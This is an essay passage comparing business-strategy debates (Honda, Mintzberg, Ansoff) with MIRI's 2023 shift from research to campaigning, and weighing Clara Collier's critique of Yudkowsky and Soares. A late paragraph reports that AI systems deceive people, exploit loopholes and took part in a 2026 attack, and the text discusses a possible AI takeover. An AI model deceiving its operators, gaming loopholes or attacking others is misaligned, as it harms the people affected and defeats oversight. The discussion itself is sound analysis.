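The best-known dispute about whether anyone had intended a strategy concerns Honda's success in the American motorcycle market. In 1975 the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) explained to the British government how Japanese manufacturers had taken over the American market for medium and large motorcycles, where the British share had fallen from 11 percent to 1 percent in six years. BCG argued that large volumes had lowered Honda's costs and prices, which won it more customers and raised its volumes further. Business schools turned the report into a case study of a clear and logical strategy.

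Richard Pascale, a management scholar, then interviewed the Honda managers who had opened the American business in 1959. They told him they had no definite strategy at the time. They had brought equal numbers of four models and expected the larger ones to sell best. The larger machines developed mechanical faults, and sales took off only when retailers outside the motorcycle trade asked for the small Super Cub.

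Pascale's 1984 article became the standard example of emergent strategy, but it has its own problems. His witnesses were recalling events from more than twenty years earlier, and people can polish a story of lucky blunders as easily as one of foresight. BCG had also written mainly about a later period, the late 1960s and early 1970s, when Honda may well have had a plan. Mair (1999), in *Learning from Japan?*, found that strategy writers had used Honda's history to support seven different theories, some of them contradictory, and had mostly ignored the company's crises.

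The history of AI safety can be misused in the same way. One critic of MIRI recalled that around 2016 Yudkowsky still expected AGI to come from symbolic AI, in which programmers write out rules and concepts by hand. The critic later looked up the old conversations, found that the recollection had some important details wrong, and told readers to treat it as unreliable.

The claim that nobody had planned MIRI's campaign rests on better evidence than people's memories. In December 2020 Soares wrote that MIRI was "searching for plans that we believe may yet have a shot at working". He is unlikely to have written that if he already intended to campaign for a halt. MIRI's secrecy at the time is weak evidence of a private plan, because it concerned research results, and a plan to persuade the public has to become public at some point. Yudkowsky's despairing essays of 2022 would also have been an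 odd way to begin such a campaign.

### Is "emergent" a polite word for muddle?

Igor Ansoff, whose 1965 book *Corporate Strategy* made him a founder of strategic planning, thought Mintzberg had treated planners unfairly. In a 1991 article he wrote that he had belonged for forty years to a school that Mintzberg "confines to obscurity". Puyt and Antoniou (2026), in *Perspectives in Strategy*, summarize his defence that the school had kept in close touch with what managers did, and dealt with the processes and abilities an organization needs to carry out a strategy as well as with plans.

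Mintzberg replied the same year in "Learning 1, Planning 0". He relied heavily on Honda, arguing that rational planners would never have tried to sell small motorcycles to Americans. He agreed that companies need both learning and planning but insisted that learning has to come first. Michael Goold, who co-wrote the BCG report, objected that trial and error is poor advice for an industry that is nearly bankrupt. Puyt and Antoniou consider the debate unsettled. When they interviewed Mintzberg in 2025, he could not remember anything about the "holistic school" in which Ansoff had placed him.

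Some of the dispute is about positions that nobody quite holds. Michael Porter, the best-known analyst of business competition, said in a 2007 interview that he completely rejected Mintzberg's premise, which he understood to mean that managers should not think about strategy in advance. Mintzberg quotes this answer in *Mike—you should have been here yesterday*. But Mintzberg had written in 1987 that his own account of Honda was overstated and that the truth lay between the extremes.

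Planners still have reason to suspect that calling a strategy "emergent" makes organizations that blundered look better than they were. By Mintzberg's own account, Honda's managers made almost every mistake they could. A single dated plan would be enough to refute the claim that a particular strategy was emergent. The claim that learning works better than planning is much harder to refute, because its supporters can call every success "learning" and every failure "muddle".

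Mintzberg's favourite recent example suggests a way to separate the two. According to IKEA, its flat-pack furniture began when a worker could not fit a table into a car and took the legs off. Somebody then pointed out that customers would have the same problem. The improvisation became a strategy only because somebody saw its wider use and the company kept doing it. MIRI's leaders did something similar when they built on the response to Yudkowsky's interview and article in 2023. MIRI's previous two years are closer to muddle or, on a kinder reading, a search.

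Later studies of many organizations have mostly found that planning helps, though modestly. *Strategic Planning and Financial Performance* pooled 29 samples, covering 2,496 organizations, and found modest correlations between planning and nine measures of performance. It also found extensive problems with how researchers had measured planning and performance. *Does Strategic Planning Improve Organizational Performance?*, by George, Walker and Monster, pooled 31 studies in 2019. It found a moderate positive effect in both companies and public bodies, according to PA Times' *Whither Strategic Planning in Public Administration?*. The benefit was clearer for reaching goals than for efficiency. In 2022, Hamann, Halw and Guenther wrote in *Meta-analysis of the corporate planning–organizational performance relationship* that how an organization's circumstances change the effect was still open to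 discussion.

None of this can show whether the early AI safety organizations were right to change course. The researchers measured whether organizations planned, not whether they followed their plans, and there is no agreed measure of performance for a charity trying to prevent extinction. *Learning to plan and planning to learn* (Brews and Hunt, 1999) is the most relevant study. Brews and Hunt studied 656 firms and concluded that good planning includes both formal plans and step-by-step adjustment, especially in unstable environments. If they are right, changing a plan does not show that an organization planned badly, and MIRI's habit of publishing targets and later reporting how far it had missed them counts in its favour.

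### Did deep learning leave them any choice?

Many of the organizations turned to governments at almost the same time. The Future of Life Institute's pause letter, Yudkowsky's article and Muehlhauser's ideas for American policy all appeared in March and April 2023. Three groups with such different histories are unlikely to have learned the same lesson independently within about a month. ChatGPT and GPT-4 are the obvious common cause, which is a reason to call these strategies imposed.

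But a common cause explains the timing of the proposals better than their content. The three proposals ranged from licences for developers to an indefinite worldwide halt, so the safety organizations had much more choice than Air Canada had about wide-body jets. Some organizations continued technical research, and when MIRI announced its new strategy, it was still sending researchers to one of them, Redwood Research.

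ChatGPT also led politicians who would previously have ignored Bourgon to invite him to speak. This gave MIRI a new option without taking away its old ones, so it was more an opportunity than pressure.

Deep learning limited MIRI's options more, because the companies had committed to large neural networks and MIRI's mathematics had little chance of influencing their designs. Outside pressure is therefore a better explanation for the decline of MIRI's research than for the start of its campaign. But MIRI could still have studied the networks that companies were building, as it had briefly planned to do with similar systems in 2016.

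One outside constraint, the law on charities, affected how MIRI campaigned but doesn't explain why it started. As a tax-exempt charity, MIRI can do only a limited amount of direct political advocacy, so it works with organizations that have more legal freedom.

### Collier's charge that MIRI did not learn

A third possibility, besides learning and outside pressure, is that MIRI was following an ideological strategy and reinterpreted its creed rather than give it up. Clara Collier makes a strong case for this reading in *More Was Possible*, her September 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book for the magazine *Asterisk*, although she does not use Mintzberg's terms. Collier is also worried about superintelligence and belongs to the same rationalist community as Yudkowsky and Soares.

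Collier argues that MIRI's core argument has stayed the same since about 2008 while the technology has changed completely. In the old version, an AI rapidly improves itself, its values change beyond recognition in the process, and it kills everyone. Yudkowsky was then imagining hand-coded programs, yet he and Soares reach the same conclusion about trained neural networks.

Collier's best evidence is how the book uses this change. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that because engineers "grow" modern AIs through training rather than designing them in detail, nobody can give them the right values. But in 2006, when Yudkowsky assumed that engineers would design AIs in detail, he also expected alien values. If both methods lead to the same result, the method is not much reason to expect it. Collier adds that training on human writing might make an AI's values more human, and calls the book's thesis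 "selectively permeable to evidence".

The other main complaint is about speed. Yudkowsky and Soares write that humanity gets only one attempt at aligning a superintelligence. Collier thinks this assumes a sudden jump in ability, an assumption the book barely defends. If AI improves gradually, people can learn from weaker systems first. Yudkowsky once expected AI to pass very quickly from the level of a village idiot to that of Einstein, but Collier points out that it has spent years between the two. Yudkowsky answered that his argument does not depend on a sudden jump.

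*Contra Collier on IABIED* replied that the book is about a superintelligence able to take over the world, which suggests that people get only one attempt at that system however gradually its predecessors improved. Collier answered in the comments that gradual progress means only that humanity might be fine, and that the book should have addressed this possibility. Both points seem right. The first takeover attempt by a sufficiently capable system could be the last, but how much people can learn from earlier systems is still an open question.

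Sabien defended MIRI against the charge about technology, but stressed that this was a personal understanding and that only Yudkowsky could speak for himself. In Sabien's account, Yudkowsky had always been fairly agnostic about how people would build AGI, and his guesses about it were side remarks. People can predict that a strong chess program will beat a person without being able to predict its moves. Similarly, MIRI's argument depends on how capable a system is and how precisely people can set its goals. Sabien thought that deep learning made matters worse, since MIRI had considered alignment hard even for a machine that its builders understood completely.

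The arithmetic can support Sabien's argument. Suppose that in 2008 someone thought hand-written and trained AI were equally likely, and put the chance of disaster at 95 percent if AI was hand-written and 99 percent if it was trained. Their overall estimate would be 97 percent. Learning that companies train their AIs would raise it to 99 percent, and learning the opposite would have lowered it to 95. This person would be responding properly to evidence about the technology, even though their estimate of the chance of disaster would hardly change.

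However, if the type of AI makes as little difference as this reply implies, then facts about present-day training can add only a few points to the case, and the book should not rely on them as much as it does. The high starting figures must come from a general argument about intelligence and goals. Another participant in the discussion noticed that Sabien was defending the claim that powerful AI would be very hard to make safe, whereas the book claims that it would almost certainly kill everyone. A general argument can support the first claim more easily than the second.

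### Stable belief or failure to learn?

Someone who keeps repeating the same conclusion may have been right all along or may be unable to learn. Old documents can help to show which. If Yudkowsky's essays from before 2010 include a complete argument for disaster that works without a sudden jump in ability, his belief was stable and did not depend on the jump. If the argument in those essays needs the jump, he kept the conclusion after losing a premise. Collier thinks the jump was central to earlier versions of the argument, which readers could check against the essays.

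Another sign is whether surprises move people in both directions. Someone who reasons well should sometimes be pleasantly surprised, so a record in which every event makes things look worse is suspicious. The 2024 update includes both good and bad surprises. GPT-4 made several people at MIRI more pessimistic, because it suggested that developers might need few further breakthroughs to build a dangerous AGI. The public's reaction made the leaders a little more hopeful. But the good news was all political, and their main conclusion about the technical problem was that they had even less hope than before.

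Predictions would be the best evidence. Sabien says that current AI systems already deceive people and exploit loopholes, as MIRI expected. In 2025 Collier could answer that openly hostile behaviour was very rare, but that answer is weaker now that AI agents have joined an attack on another company in 2026. Neither side's examples settle much, because hardly anyone wrote down beforehand what they would expect to see if they were wrong. MIRI could still do this, for example by stating how capable AI agents would have to become without deceiving their operators before it would lower its estimate of the danger. If such agents then appeared and MIRI did not lower its estimate, Collier's charge would be very hard to answer.

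MIRI does not completely fit the ideological type. Bourgon wrote in the update that if an old MIRI belief or strategy turned out to be wrong, "we should just ditch" it. The same document includes Thiergart's dissent, and one commenter on it wrote that some people at MIRI were much more optimistic than Soares. MIRI also gave up a fundamental belief when Yudkowsky stopped assuming that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Since then, though, it has been much more willing to change its strategy than its view of the danger.

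### A test for learning

Two questions help separate learning from pressure. Could the leaders have carried on as before with the money and people they had? And did something they found out lead them to give up a belief they had held before the change?

| | They gave up an earlier belief | They gave up no earlier belief |
|---|---|---|
| **They could have carried on** | Learning | Preference or ideology |
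| **They could not have carried on** | Pressure that also taught them something | Pressure alone |

MIRI could have continued its research in 2023, since it had ample reserves and no parent institution to stop it. Its leaders also stopped believing that research offered more hope than a treaty after seeing how the public responded to Yudkowsky. The turn to campaigning therefore counts as learning, at least about politics. The main weakness of this conclusion is that the clearest description of the earlier belief comes from the document in which MIRI explained why it had abandoned that belief.

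Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to MIRI is a better example of strategic learning than its later openness to regulation, which is known mainly from Muehlhauser's personal proposals. Nobody could have forced Open Philanthropy to give more, and it had warned in 2016 that its support would probably end without a stronger case for the research. The favourable review of logical induction then changed its estimate of how valuable MIRI's work might be.

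Open Philanthropy also learned, and the evidence for this is better than in MIRI's case because it had published its doubts and its standard beforehand. But it learned from a single reviewer, while most of its advisers remained sceptical. The review covered logical induction, mathematics that MIRI had already published. By the time of the grant, MIRI had started the confidential engineering programme that became its main effort, and a favourable review of logical induction gave Open Philanthropy little reason to expect that programme to succeed.
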